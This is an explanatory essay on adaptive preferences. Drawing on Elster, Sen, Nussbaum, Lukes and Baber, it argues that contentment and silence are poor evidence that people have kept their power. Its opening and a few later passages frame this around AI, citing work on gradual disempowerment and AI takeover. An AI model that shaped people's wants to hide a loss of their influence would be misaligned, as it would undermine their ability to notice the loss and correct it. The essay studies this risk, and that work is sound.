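# Adaptive preferences and contentment as a mask for disempowerment

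## Preferences, contentment and power: the basic ideas

In Aesop's *The Fox and the Grapes*, a thirsty fox finds a bunch of grapes ripening on a vine high above the ground. He jumps for the grapes repeatedly but can't reach them, then walks away and says that they are sour.

An adaptive preference is a preference explained at least partly by the belief that the alternatives are out of reach. The fox in the fable has one if he has really stopped wanting the grapes, but not if he still wants them and is only saving face. Jon Elster named the phenomenon, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used it to question what very poor people's reports of satisfaction show. Adaptive preferences matter because moral philosophy, economics and ordinary politics all rely on what people say they want. Someone who has reduced her wants to fit a life with few options may truthfully report that she has what she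 wants, and an observer who relies on that report will not learn how little she can do.

Artificial intelligence raises the question now because it can both reduce people's influence and affect what they want. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls a loss of influence over culture "self-concealing" because culture shapes the wants by which people would notice the loss.

### What a person wants and what she can get

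The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns what is better, subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a word like "good" can apply to a single thing.

The feasible set is the set of options a person can obtain or do. In the usual model of choice, her preferences are separate from her feasible set. She ranks all the alternatives, including those that are not feasible, and then chooses the highest-ranked feasible one. Someone who cannot afford to travel can still prefer visiting Lisbon to staying at home.

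Let *g* stand for the fox eating the grapes, *n* for his going without, and ≻ for "is preferred to". When he arrives, *g* ≻ *n*. His feasible set contains only *n*, though he does not know it yet. When he leaves, *n* ≻ *g*. His feasible set is the same, but his belief about it has changed, and his ranking has changed with it. He cannot strictly prefer each option to the other, so the new ranking replaces the old one. An observer who arrives after the change finds that the fox has what he prefers.

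Because a belief triggers adaptation, adaptation can happen even when the belief is false. A tenant who wrongly thinks only owners may vote at her building's meetings can lose interest in voting, even though nobody would have stopped her.

Wants for unavailable things also rarely show in behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Adaptation shows one problem with his proposal, because once the fox has stopped jumping for the grapes, he behaves the same way whether or not he still wants them.

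### Satisfied preferences and contented people

Preference satisfaction is the degree to which a person gets what she prefers. Philosophers use "satisfaction" here much as lawyers do when they say a contract's conditions are satisfied. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a paper on the view that morality should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, formally defines S's preference that *p* as satisfied if and only if *p*. S need not know that *p*, or feel anything about it. If a mother wants her estranged son to be well and he is, her preference is satisfied, even if she hears nothing from him and lies awake worrying.

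Contentment is the state of mind of being satisfied with one's situation and not wanting it changed. *Contentment* (Veenhoven, 2014) ties it to how far a person perceives that she is getting what she wants, which she judges by comparing life as it is with life as it should be. The mother is not content, even though her preference is satisfied. A saver who wants a safe retirement will not get one if her adviser has secretly spent her money, but she may be perfectly content until she finds out.

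Adaptation can raise both preference satisfaction and contentment. The gap in Veenhoven's comparison closes if a person's life improves or if she lowers her idea of how life should be. The fox ends up with what he prefers in the strict sense, and he need not feel any want. This is awkward for preferentialism, the view that only the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself. As Elster observed in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a utilitarian would find no loss of welfare in keeping the fox from grapes that he already thinks sour. Few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes a life go well, and those who defend refined versions of the theory have to decide which preferences to leave out.

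LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the outcome of adaptation as subjective well-being higher than the person's objective circumstances warrant. Judging this requires a measure of those circumstances that does not depend on the person's feelings, and power is one candidate.

### Disempowerment as a fact about what people can do

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates two senses of power. Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power-over is the ability to get someone else to do what she would not otherwise do. He then distinguishes three ways of losing out:

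- Incapacitation is the loss of the power-to that people need to build a flourishing life, for instance to get food and shelter or form social ties.
- Domination is subjection to someone's illegitimate power-over. It can exist even if the powerful party never uses the power.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

None of these definitions mentions how anyone feels, but attitudes can still matter through consent. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and assigns the positions with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. If consent makes the arrangement legitimate, a team that consents only because it has never imagined playing any other way is a hard case. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power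 illegitimate, but he suggests that one factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. This can be judged without knowing whether those people are happy.

A simpler definition of disempowerment is enough for most purposes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence to AI step by step, and describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Disempowerment in this sense is the loss of that ability, whether or not anyone feels the loss. It comes in degrees, and a person can become disempowered while growing richer if her share of the decisions shrinks.

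*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, measures something different, which it calls situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. The measure concerns what happens to her in a given situation, not her wider capacities. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values therefore counts as hardly disempowered, even though he controls almost nothing.

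A person can regularly get what she wants without having any influence, as the political theorist Brian Barry showed. Barry, whose definitions appear in *Power and Luck* (2012), called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you try "decisiveness". Suppose two members of a club each get the decision they favour nine times in ten when they speak up. The first would have got it just as often by staying at home, so her luck is 0.9 and her decisiveness is 0. The second would have got it only three times in ten by staying at home, so her luck is 0.3 and her decisiveness is 0.6. Because people with the same rate of success can differ in this way, Barry measured power by the amount of opposition a person could overcome, which depends on what would happen if other people wanted something else.

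In these terms, adapting one's preferences is a way of becoming lucky. Someone who comes to want whatever was going to happen anyway has a luck of 1, so trying can add nothing to it. She will rank highest on a count of satisfied preferences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) names several things such a count omits, including whether the person has meaningful options, whether she can refuse or leave, and whether she can still revise her goals.

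### The inference from silence

People often reason from the absence of complaint to the absence of loss. Set out in full, the reasoning has three steps:

1. People who lose something they value complain.
2. These people do not complain.
3. So they have lost nothing they value.

Anyone who accepts the first two statements must accept the third, but the first can be false when people's preferences adapt. A person can lose something she values, stop valuing it because it is gone, and so have no complaint by the time anyone asks.

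If "value" refers only to what people value now, the adapted person is not an exception to the first step, because she no longer values what she has lost. But the conclusion then means only that these people have lost nothing they value today. They could still have lost a great deal that they valued last year, and have very little power.

People also keep quiet because they are afraid, because nobody is listening, or because they do not know what happened to them. A frightened person still has a grievance and may tell it to an interviewer she trusts. An uninformed person would have one once she learned the facts. But trust and information may not draw a complaint from someone who has adapted, since she may already be speaking freely and know exactly what she has lost.

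Political scientists argued over a version of this inference in the 1960s and 1970s. Nelson Polsby and other "pluralists" studied power by watching who won open disputes over policy, and they identified people's interests with the policy preferences they expressed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful groups also keep issues off the agenda, so researchers must look for private grievances too. If researchers found none, Bachrach and Baratz told them to presume a consensus. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), criticized both sides for assuming that people who feel no grievance have no interests that the use of power harms. He argued that the supreme exercise of power may be to prevent grievances from forming, so that people accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it. Equating the absence of grievance with genuine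 consensus, he wrote, rules out manipulated consensus "by definitional fiat". In a later interview, IWM's *When and how is power visible in politics?*, he spoke of power that removes even the possibility of protest.

Lukes was writing about power that some people have over others. Adaptation is broader because it can happen without anyone trying to change a person's preferences, as when the fox stops wanting the grapes it can't reach.

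Polsby had already objected that if an analyst may assign "real" interests to people, she can charge them with false consciousness whenever they disagree with her, and no evidence could ever show her to be wrong. Lukes replied that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Polsby's worry is a good reason not to treat silence as proof of oppression. But it does not restore the inference that silent people have lost nothing, because one can doubt that inference without claiming to know what they really want.

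Silence is weaker evidence that people have lost nothing when adaptation is more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of people who have lost nothing are silent, as are 20% of people who have lost something. Silence is then almost five times as likely among those who have lost nothing. If adaptation raises the second figure to 80%, silence is only about 1.2 times as likely among them, which makes it very weak evidence.

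### Four people who do not complain

Imagine a block of flats whose tenants once voted on rents and repairs. The landlord has since taken the vote away from everyone except a small committee. A surveyor asks four tenants whether they are satisfied with how the block is run and whether they want anything changed. All four are satisfied, and none wants a change.

Ruth is content and has power. She sits on the committee, usually gets the repairs she asks for, and has sometimes won against the landlord's wishes.

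Tomasz had a seat too, and gave it to his sister when his daughter was born. He knew what he was giving up, and he can have it back when he asks. Bales's basketball team is in a similar position, and Sharma and colleagues likewise hold that deference is not disempowering in itself, though they warn that it can do harm without informed consent or adequate safeguards. The right to take the seat back matters because if Tomasz had given it up for good, he would have lost influence in the plain sense, however clear-headed the decision. Whether that loss was bad for him would be a separate question.

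Greta never went to a meeting while she had a vote, and she barely noticed when the landlord took it away. The conclusion of the three-step inference, that she has lost nothing she values, is true of her, but she has still lost power. If the landlord doubles the rent next year, she may want to vote against the increase, and she won't be able to.

Walter spent years at those meetings arguing about the roof, and he was furious when he lost the right to vote. Two years later he says the meetings were a waste of good evenings and he would not go back. If he thinks so at least partly because he believes he can't get the vote back, his preference is adaptive, like that of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

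The surveyor's form shows the same answers for all four. To tell Ruth from the others, the surveyor would need to know who can change a decision, which she could learn from the building's rules and minutes. To tell Tomasz, Greta and Walter apart, she would need their histories, and even a full history may leave Walter's case open. Perhaps the meetings really were a waste of time, and he only needed a free evening to realize it. A change of mind can follow a loss without being caused by it. One person can also fit more than one category. Tomasz, for example, might have given up his seat easily because he had already decided, after years of losing votes, that it was not worth having.

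## How wants shrink to fit what is available

Walter, the tenant who lost his vote, may have stopped wanting it because he believed he could not get it back. Jon Elster examined how such a belief could change a want in his essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), which he reworked as a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983).

### The mechanism

In Elster's account, adaptation starts when a person wants something and believes they can't have it. This combination is hard to live with, so it produces tension. Without noticing, the person then comes to value the unavailable option less, and the tension eases.

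Elster describes adaptation as a causal process that happens "behind my back", not a decision to value something less. He thinks something like a drive governs it, rather than a conscious desire. His example is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the way people relieve the discomfort of clashing attitudes. Because the person is unaware of the process, she will explain her new preference in some other way. If Walter has adapted, he will say that the meetings were dull, which may also be true.

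The fable fits this account imperfectly, because the fox forms a belief, probably a false one, that the grapes are sour. Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* that the fox could have stopped wanting the grapes without making any mistake. Elster treats such false beliefs as wishful thinking or rationalisation, and keeps "adaptive" for changes in what a person values. A man who misses a promotion may console himself with the thought that his superiors fear his ability, which misreads the situation, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in what he values.

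Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks that in many of Elster's examples, people who can't have a thing work up a dislike of it and habitually dwell on its defects, but still desire it underneath. This would explain why they want it again as soon as they can have it. If Breakey is right, some people who seem to have adapted have kept their old desires.

### What it costs to keep the fox from the grapes

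Utilitarians judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Elster asked why wants should determine what is just if the process that forms them has already decided the choice in advance.

Suppose the fox can reach both grapes and berries, and values grapes at 10 and berries at 6. A farmer then fences off the vine, the fox lives on berries, and after a while he values grapes at only 4. The fence leaves him worse off by 10 − 6 = 4 on his old values, but no worse off on his new ones, because he would now choose berries even if the fence came down. If the farmer asks the fox before building the fence, she finds a reason not to build it, but if she waits a year to ask, she finds no reason to remove it, only because the fence has changed what he wants.

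A utilitarian might reply that the fox used to get 10 units of satisfaction and now gets 6, so he is worse off whatever he now thinks of grapes. Elster accepts that cardinal utilitarians, who measure and add up satisfaction, can say this. Ordinal utilitarians can't, because they use only rankings. The fox ranked grapes above berries before the fence and below them afterwards, and ordinal utilitarians have no way to choose between the two rankings.

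Elster argues that the cardinal reply gives the wrong answer in other cases, and his main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes that industrialisation gave people more but that their wants grew faster than their means of satisfying them. The figures below, invented to match his assumptions, show the total satisfaction people would get from three ways of life.

| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | Industrial life with the benefits spread more widely |
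|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Judged by industrial wants | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Before industrialisation, people had the life they ranked highest. Afterwards they would have hated to go back, but they also wanted a better life than they had. An ordinal utilitarian has two conflicting rankings, so cannot recommend either life. A cardinal utilitarian compares the 10 units of utility people used to get with the 7 they get now, and concludes that they should have stayed as they were.

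Elster rejected that conclusion. He thought people became frustrated partly because they had stopped cutting their wants down to fit a narrow life, and that this gain in autonomy could outweigh some loss of satisfaction. He compared adaptation to taking tranquillisers, which nobody regards as a good way to solve social problems.

Elster admitted one of the argument's weak points, which is that the frustration might have come from unrealistic hopes rather than larger wants. A utilitarian could then discount it as the product of false beliefs. The same doubt applies to a wartime study of American soldiers, which found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The finding fits both the sociologist Robert Merton's explanation, that the soldiers' hopes were excessive, and Elster's suggestion that they might have stopped adapting once promotion became a real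 prospect.

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objects that the top row of the table requires pre-industrial people to have had preferences about an industrial society they had never seen. Elster also relies on the value of autonomy without being able to define autonomy. He could list processes that make a want less than autonomous, but he would not say that a want free of them was therefore autonomous.

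### Other reasons why wants and options match

A person can prefer an available option without having adapted to it. She may have learned more about it, for example. Elster discusses a farm labourer who prefers the countryside to a better-paid life in the city. If he moves and later prefers the city, he may have learned what city life is like or resigned himself to it. Elster would check which life the labourer prefers after moving back. He should still prefer the city if he had learned something, but come to prefer the countryside again if he had adapted.

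The difference matters because a preference deserves more weight when the person has experienced both lives rather than only one. Elster did not think that people should try everything, though. He wrote that children who spent every second year in the countryside would make a better-informed choice but would have less character.

Addiction complicates this comparison, because an addict's want may also persist after he returns to his old surroundings, even though he has learned nothing that supports it.

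In precommitment, a person deliberately restricts her own options, so her wants shape her options rather than the reverse. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he already wanted to sail past the Sirens. Elster says that some people marry to stop themselves from leaving on a whim. Precommitment can turn into adaptation if the couple later want to stay only because leaving has become so difficult. He adds that others avoid marriage because they want to be sure their love is not an adaptive preference. Mongin describes a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. The soldier restricts his own options as Ulysses did, but he may also hope to grow braver once he can't leave.

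Counter-adaptive wants move away from whatever is available. Elster's example is a man who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Mongin objects that this man can move whenever he likes, so the options open to him never change, only his location. Wanting a fruit because it is forbidden is a clearer case.

Constantly wanting something different can leave a person worse off. Elster takes an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which a person with two goods welcomes any change that gives him more of the one he has less of. He starts with 1/2 of the first good and 3/2 of the second, and moves in turn to 3/4 and 1/2, to 1/4 and 3/4, and to 3/8 and 1/4. He sees each move as an improvement, yet his total falls from 2 to 5/8. Losing this kind of preference would make him both more autonomous and better off. Someone who stops adapting his wants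 to what is available may become more autonomous but less satisfied, so adaptation is the harder case for a utilitarian.

### Adaptation without a manipulator

When poor or powerless people are content with little, it is natural to suspect that somebody taught them to be. Elster finds Lukes's claim about power over people's desires ambiguous. It could mean that rulers deliberately produce these desires, or only that their subjects' desires happen to suit them.

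Elster thought the deliberate version implausible. Following Paul Veyne, a historian of authority in classical antiquity, he held that rulers can lead their subjects to admire them only if they are not trying to. In the same way, nobody can make another person spontaneous by ordering her to be.

Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but that does not fully explain why the subjects are content unless we can show how the benefit brings the contentment about. Elster thinks relief from frustration explains it better, writing that "what explains it is that it is good for the subjects". People without power may even work out their own doctrine that justifies their position, but this does not mean they chose the position, since the doctrine came after it.

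If this is right, Walter's landlord never had to persuade him of anything. He took away the vote, and Walter may then have stopped wanting it on his own. An investigator who found no propaganda therefore could not conclude that the landlord's actions had no effect on Walter's wants. The landlord is still responsible for taking the vote, even if he never thought about what Walter would want afterwards.

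Elster argues more convincingly that wants can adapt without deliberate manipulation than that such manipulation does not happen. Evidence from the ancient world cannot show that nobody ever changes other people's wants on purpose, and elsewhere in the essay Elster condemns doing so as an attack on autonomy.

### Two tests and their limits

No one can tell from a person's present wants whether she has adapted, so Elster looked for further evidence. One of his tests is whether she is free to do otherwise. If a woman wants to go to church and knows she is free to go or to stay at home, then a lack of alternatives does not explain why she wants to go.

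The test rules out only adaptation. The woman might still want to go because a preacher manipulated her, for instance, and Elster says that other disreputable processes could have produced a want that passes the test.

People can also fail the test without having adapted. In a town where everyone must attend church, a devout woman is not free to stay at home, but she might have gone anyway. Elster suggests looking at the rest of her wants. If she wants many things she can't have, she evidently doesn't cut her wants to fit what is available, which is some reason to think her wish to attend is not adaptive.

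Elster also saw that the test works less well for welfare than for freedom. The fox is always free not to eat the berries, so that freedom doesn't help explain why he likes them. For welfare, Elster therefore relies on probabilities, arguing that adaptation is more likely when a person has few options and wants nothing beyond them.

Another difficulty is that an adapted preference can outlast its cause. Suppose the landlord gives Walter his vote back, and Walter knows it but stays at home. He passes the test because he is now free to do otherwise, even though his dislike of meetings may have begun as an adaptation to having no vote.

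Elster's other test, which he applied to the farm labourer, is reversibility. If Walter starts going to meetings again once he has a vote, his loss of interest was probably adaptive. If he stays away, he may have learned that he likes free evenings, or he may have adapted for so long that the new preference has stuck. Elster concedes that irreversibility does not prove learning, since addiction can be irreversible too. He also concedes that people can lose a preference they acquired by learning. Nobody can run the test if the lost option never comes back, which is the case for many losses.

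A labourer who prefers the city when he lives in the city and the countryside when he lives in the countryside may just be adapting again each time he moves, so the reversal does not show which preference to trust. Elster distinguishes this readaptation from release, in which a person stops adapting. The clearest sign of release is that she most wants something that is not available to her.

Elster tentatively added a condition for autonomous preferences that compares a person's rankings before and after a change in which options are feasible for her. Her preferences violate the condition if she strictly prefers some option *x* to another option *y* before the change, and *y* to *x* after it. The condition allows her to become indifferent between options she used to rank, or to start ranking options she was indifferent between.

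The fox violates the condition because he first rates grapes 10 and berries 6, then rates grapes 4 and berries 6. If his rating of grapes had fallen only to 6, he would have satisfied it. In Elster's own example, a free man would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard to being a free civilian.

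Mongin uses the Industrial Revolution example to show that this condition can conflict with Elster's other evidence. Industrial workers wanted a life better than any they could get, which suggests that they had not adapted. But they had also reversed their ranking of pre-industrial and industrial life, which the condition forbids. The condition also forbids some reversals that come from learning, since someone who tries a thing she expected to dislike may sensibly change her mind about it.

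### Changing one's wants on purpose

A person who sees that she is frustrated, and understands why, may set out to change what she wants. Elster calls this character planning and associates it with the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza. The planner acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster believed she could become more satisfied without becoming less autonomous.

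She can succeed only up to a point. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster wrote that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their characters. People can't reach some states of mind by trying to, just as insomniacs can't make themselves fall asleep.

Elster claimed that character planning and adaptation also tend to have different results, because adaptation tends to overshoot. To stop feeling deprived, the fox only needs to lower his valuation of grapes from 10 to 6, the value of the berries he can have, but he lowers it to 4. A planner could in principle stop at 6.

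Adaptation also tends to lower the value people place on what they can't have, whereas in planning they try to value what they can have more. A planning fox would still value grapes at 10 but cultivate a taste for berries until he valued them at 10 too. Neither he nor the fox who adapts would feel deprived, but the planner would get 10 from his meal and the other would get 6. Elster gives the human example of a man in an imperfect marriage, who can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down or learn to appreciate his wife.

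Mongin notes that nobody had tested the claim about overshooting, and that mixed cases such as the soldier at the front would make it hard to test. He also doubts that ordinary utility theory can express the difference between upgrading and downgrading, because its scales have no fixed zero, so adding the same number to every value changes nothing. A fox who starts with grapes at 10 and berries at 6 could adapt by downgrading grapes to 4 or by upgrading berries to 12. His final preferences are the same either way, because 4 and 6 become 10 and 12 when 6 is added to each. Telling the two changes apart requires a measure of how good each option is for the fox in absolute terms, which his choices do not provide.

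*Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) instead argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and that sour grapes does not. The fox likes these grapes because he likes sweet, juicy fruit. If he ranks these grapes lower but still likes sweet, juicy fruit, his ranking no longer fits his reasons. A character planner changes his reasons too. He might learn to enjoy sharper flavours, which would give him grounds for preferring the berries.

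An observer could apply this test by asking what else the fox likes and why, without knowing exactly when or how he changed his mind. But the test would miss an adaptation that had spread to his reasons. After some years without grapes, the fox might have stopped liking anything sweet, and his preferences would be coherent again even though he had never decided to change them.

Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that deliberately resigning oneself to oppressive necessity can compromise freedom and autonomy just as unnoticed adaptation can. For example, a wife whose husband controls all the money may see that her wants make her miserable and consciously train herself to want nothing that she would have to ask him for. She fits Elster's description of a character planner, even though her life is hardly a model of freedom. She acts on a second-order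 desire, and she may revise her reasons so thoroughly that her preferences are coherent.

Zimmerman contrasts the wife's kind of resignation with character building guided by a person's own values, but he finds it unclear how the two differ. The wife might say that she values peace at home and has acted on that value. Anyone who replies that the value isn't really hers needs a way to tell which values are, and knowing that she acted deliberately isn't enough to tell.

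Other critics think Elster is too hard on people who adjust without a plan. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) rejects his view that fitting one's desires to what one can achieve is fundamentally incompatible with autonomy and rationality. Breakey argues that giving up a hopeless want is often wise, since it spares a person disappointment and wasted effort, and that people commonly do it half-deliberately. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to grow up, is shaping his wants on purpose, even without anything like a Stoic regimen. If Walter told himself one evening to stop minding about the roof, and the minding then faded without further effort, his change of mind was partly character planning and partly adaptation.

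## Why contentment does not show that a person has power

Elster studied how people come to want less. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more concerned with what happens when someone judges how well these people live by how satisfied they are. His argument applies however they came to want less. If one of Walter's neighbours follows the Stoics and trains herself to ignore a leak in her bedroom ceiling, Elster could respect her choice, but her bedroom would still be wet.

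### Sen's argument about measurement

Sen developed the argument in the 1980s. It has two premises and two conclusions:

1. People who stay deprived for a long time, with no realistic hope of change, tend to adjust their desires to what seems feasible, because this makes life bearable.
2. Measures of utility record how happy people are, or how far they get what they now desire.
3. So a deprived person who has adjusted her desires scores higher than an equally deprived person who has not.
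4. So measures of utility understate deprivation, most of all among the people who have adjusted most.

The first premise is a claim about psychology. Sen wrote that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get" (quoted in LibreTexts). His argument does not require this to be true of everyone. His best-known illustration, which Lukes retells, is a survey from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows called themselves ill or in indifferent health, although women were worse off in health and nutrition.

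This error could affect who gets help. Suppose Asha eats 1,500 calories a day and wants no more, Bela eats 1,500 but wants 2,500, and Chitra eats 2,000 but wants 2,800. An official scores each woman by dividing the calories she eats by the calories she wants, so Asha scores 100%, Bela 60% and Chitra 71%. If he has spare food, he will help Bela first and Asha last, even though Asha eats 500 calories a day less than Chitra.

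A utilitarian might ask what the official has understated. If welfare means getting what one wants, Asha lacks nothing that matters to her. Sen has to hold that hunger is bad for a person whether or not she minds it, which is easy to accept because hunger damages her body. It is less obvious that losing a vote harms a tenant who doesn't want one. One reason to think it does is that she may need the vote later, as Greta would if the landlord doubled her rent.

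Contentment is poor evidence of power, whichever view of welfare is correct. A tenant can be satisfied whether or not she can change her landlord's decisions.

Sen counted happiness among the things people have reason to value, and someone who has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies" is better off for the pleasure. But he objected to using happiness as the measure of everything else.

### Measuring what people can do

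Sen proposed looking at capabilities instead. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person has reason to value, such as being well nourished, reading a newspaper or taking part in politics. He used the word "functionings" for what a person actually does or is. He illustrated the difference with two people who are going without food, one because he is fasting and the other because he has none. Their functioning is the same, but only the fasting man has the capability to eat.

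Sen looked beyond income because people need different amounts of it to do the same things. A man who uses a wheelchair may have to spend far more than his neighbour to get to work. An official who measured capabilities would ask what food Asha and Bela could each obtain, and would treat them alike if they could obtain the same food.

Capabilities are close to what Bales calls power-to, so measuring them comes closer to measuring power than measuring satisfaction does. But adaptation can still distort a measure of capabilities. As LibreTexts points out, a person may have an opportunity but believe that she doesn't, or that she ought not to take it. A girl who could stay on at school may leave because she thinks education is not for people like her. A researcher who counts only opportunities will record that she had the chance and freely turned it down.

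The researcher must also decide which capabilities to count. Sen left this to public reasoning. He accepted the use of lists but objected to theorists fixing a single list without public discussion, because what belongs on a list depends on its purpose and on what the people concerned think after debating it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside him, wanted a basis for constitutional guarantees that every government should respect, so she drew up a list of ten central capabilities. They include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's environment, which covers political participation, property and the right to seek work on equal terms.

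Adaptation is a problem for public reasoning because people who have grown up expecting little may leave off the list the very capabilities they have stopped hoping for. Sen's defence is that public discussion can change what people want, since they may hear of possibilities they had not considered. How well this works depends on who takes part, because if everyone has the same low expectations, there may be nobody to suggest anything better.

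Nussbaum's list does not depend on what the members of such a group want, but it can be criticised as paternalistic. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that the list conflicts with some women's own preferences. She answers in part that governments should guarantee capabilities but leave people free not to use them, so that a woman with the right to vote, for example, need not vote. Nussbaum admits that this only partly avoids the problem, because her list assumes an ideal of critical reflection that many people do not practise.

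In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum places her view between two extremes, which she calls subjective welfarism and platonism. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal weight in social choice, so it leaves no ground for criticising an unjust institution that people have accepted. Platonism gives people's desires no weight in deciding what is good, which ignores what they have learned from experience. Nussbaum begins with an independent argument for the central capabilities, then uses what people want after reflection, and with better information, as limited further support.

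She supports this approach with the case of severely malnourished women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food. They were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

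The women were more discontented with their living conditions after the programme than before it, so anyone who judged it by their contentment might have called it a failure. Nussbaum takes their later view more seriously because they had experienced both ways of life. Her account of their earlier state is less secure. She writes that they "apparently" felt no anger, but villagers may have had complaints they did not think worth making to an official who had never helped them.

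### Jayamma and the better job

Nussbaum's account of Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln, raises the same doubt more strongly. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children. She also did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, she didn't protest or spend time wishing for another life, because she knew that this was how things were and would be.

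Nussbaum calls Jayamma a great defender of her bodily integrity, and contrasts her with Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with it. But Nussbaum thinks Jayamma accepted her pay and her husband's spending more fully than Vasanti accepted the abuse, because Jayamma seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. If so, she could not complain of an injustice even to herself.

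The philosopher Harriet Baber, who first raised her objection in 2007, thinks that Nussbaum has misread the case. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that Jayamma was making the best of a bad set of options. She had seen how life went for women like her and reasonably concluded that she would not get a better job. She also saw no point in being miserable about it. Baber sets out her preferences, from best to worst, as follows:

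1. A better job, without feeling outraged or frustrated.
2. Her present bad job, without feeling outraged or frustrated.
3. Her present bad job, with outrage and frustration.

Only the second and third options were available, so Jayamma took the second. Baber says Jayamma would have eagerly taken a better job if offered one. On this reading, her circumstances limited her choices without distorting her preferences.

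Baber's argument depends on a distinction between desire and preference. She takes Nussbaum to use "desire" for something a person feels, such as a craving. Baber uses "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with the relevant information. A dieter who has trained herself not to crave cheese still prefers it to tofu if she would choose it were it not fattening. Baber thinks the fox likewise preferred grapes all along, because he would have jumped for them as soon as they came within reach. She therefore denies that preferences change in the typical case of sour grapes. She accepts that real adaptive preferences exist but thinks they are rarer than many writers suppose.

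If she is right, a preference utilitarian can explain why Jayamma is badly off and why someone should help her. Jayamma would be better off in the job she prefers, even if she never thinks about it. Suppressing a desire spares a person frustration, but satisfying the preference behind it would be better still.

This defends utilitarianism only by giving up reported satisfaction as evidence. On Baber's definition, a person can be mistaken about her own preferences, or prefer something she has never heard of, so an economist could not find out what Jayamma prefers by asking whether she is satisfied or by watching her go to work at the kiln. Baber and Nussbaum disagree about Jayamma's state of mind, but neither would take her lack of complaint as a sign that she was doing well.

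### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Baber calls Nussbaum's reading highly speculative because Nussbaum never talked with Jayamma about what she thought her rights were. But Baber offers no interview either, so her claim that Jayamma would have gladly taken a better job is also a guess, though a plausible one.

A real job offer would help to test Baber's view. Suppose a neighbouring kiln began to pay women the men's wage. Baber would expect Jayamma to apply as soon as she heard, without anyone first teaching her about her rights. If Jayamma believed the offer and could safely leave but still stayed, this would count against Baber's view. But she might stay because she feared her employer or owed him money, and a researcher who missed this would wrongly attribute her decision to her attitude. Serene Khader, a philosopher whom LibreTexts cites, warns against this mistake.

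Even if Jayamma took the job, Nussbaum could be right that she had never thought of her low pay as unjust, because people are often glad of a rise they did not feel entitled to. An interviewer could test whether she had a sense of injustice by asking what she would think of a kiln where men did heavier work than women for less pay. If she called that unfair but saw nothing unfair in her own pay, her answers would support Nussbaum's reading.

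Taking the job would not rule out adaptation either. An adaptive preference can reverse when the missing option appears, so Jayamma might have begun to want a better job only when she heard of one. The interviewer would need to learn what Jayamma wanted before then. The interviewer could ask her in private which of two jobs she would choose if both were open to her, whether she kept track of what other kilns paid, and whether she hoped her children would do the same work. A woman who had knowingly settled for the least bad option should be able to answer readily, while one who had adapted might say that the work suited her or that the jobs seemed equally good.

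The change in the Andhra Pradesh village fits both readings. Baber thinks the women always preferred clean water and needed only information about what they could get. Nussbaum thinks the programme also challenged what they had been willing to put up with. A fairer test would divide similar villages into two groups. Officials would tell both groups that the government would supply water to villages that asked for it, but would hold discussions about health and rights in only one group. If both groups asked for water equally quickly, information was probably enough.

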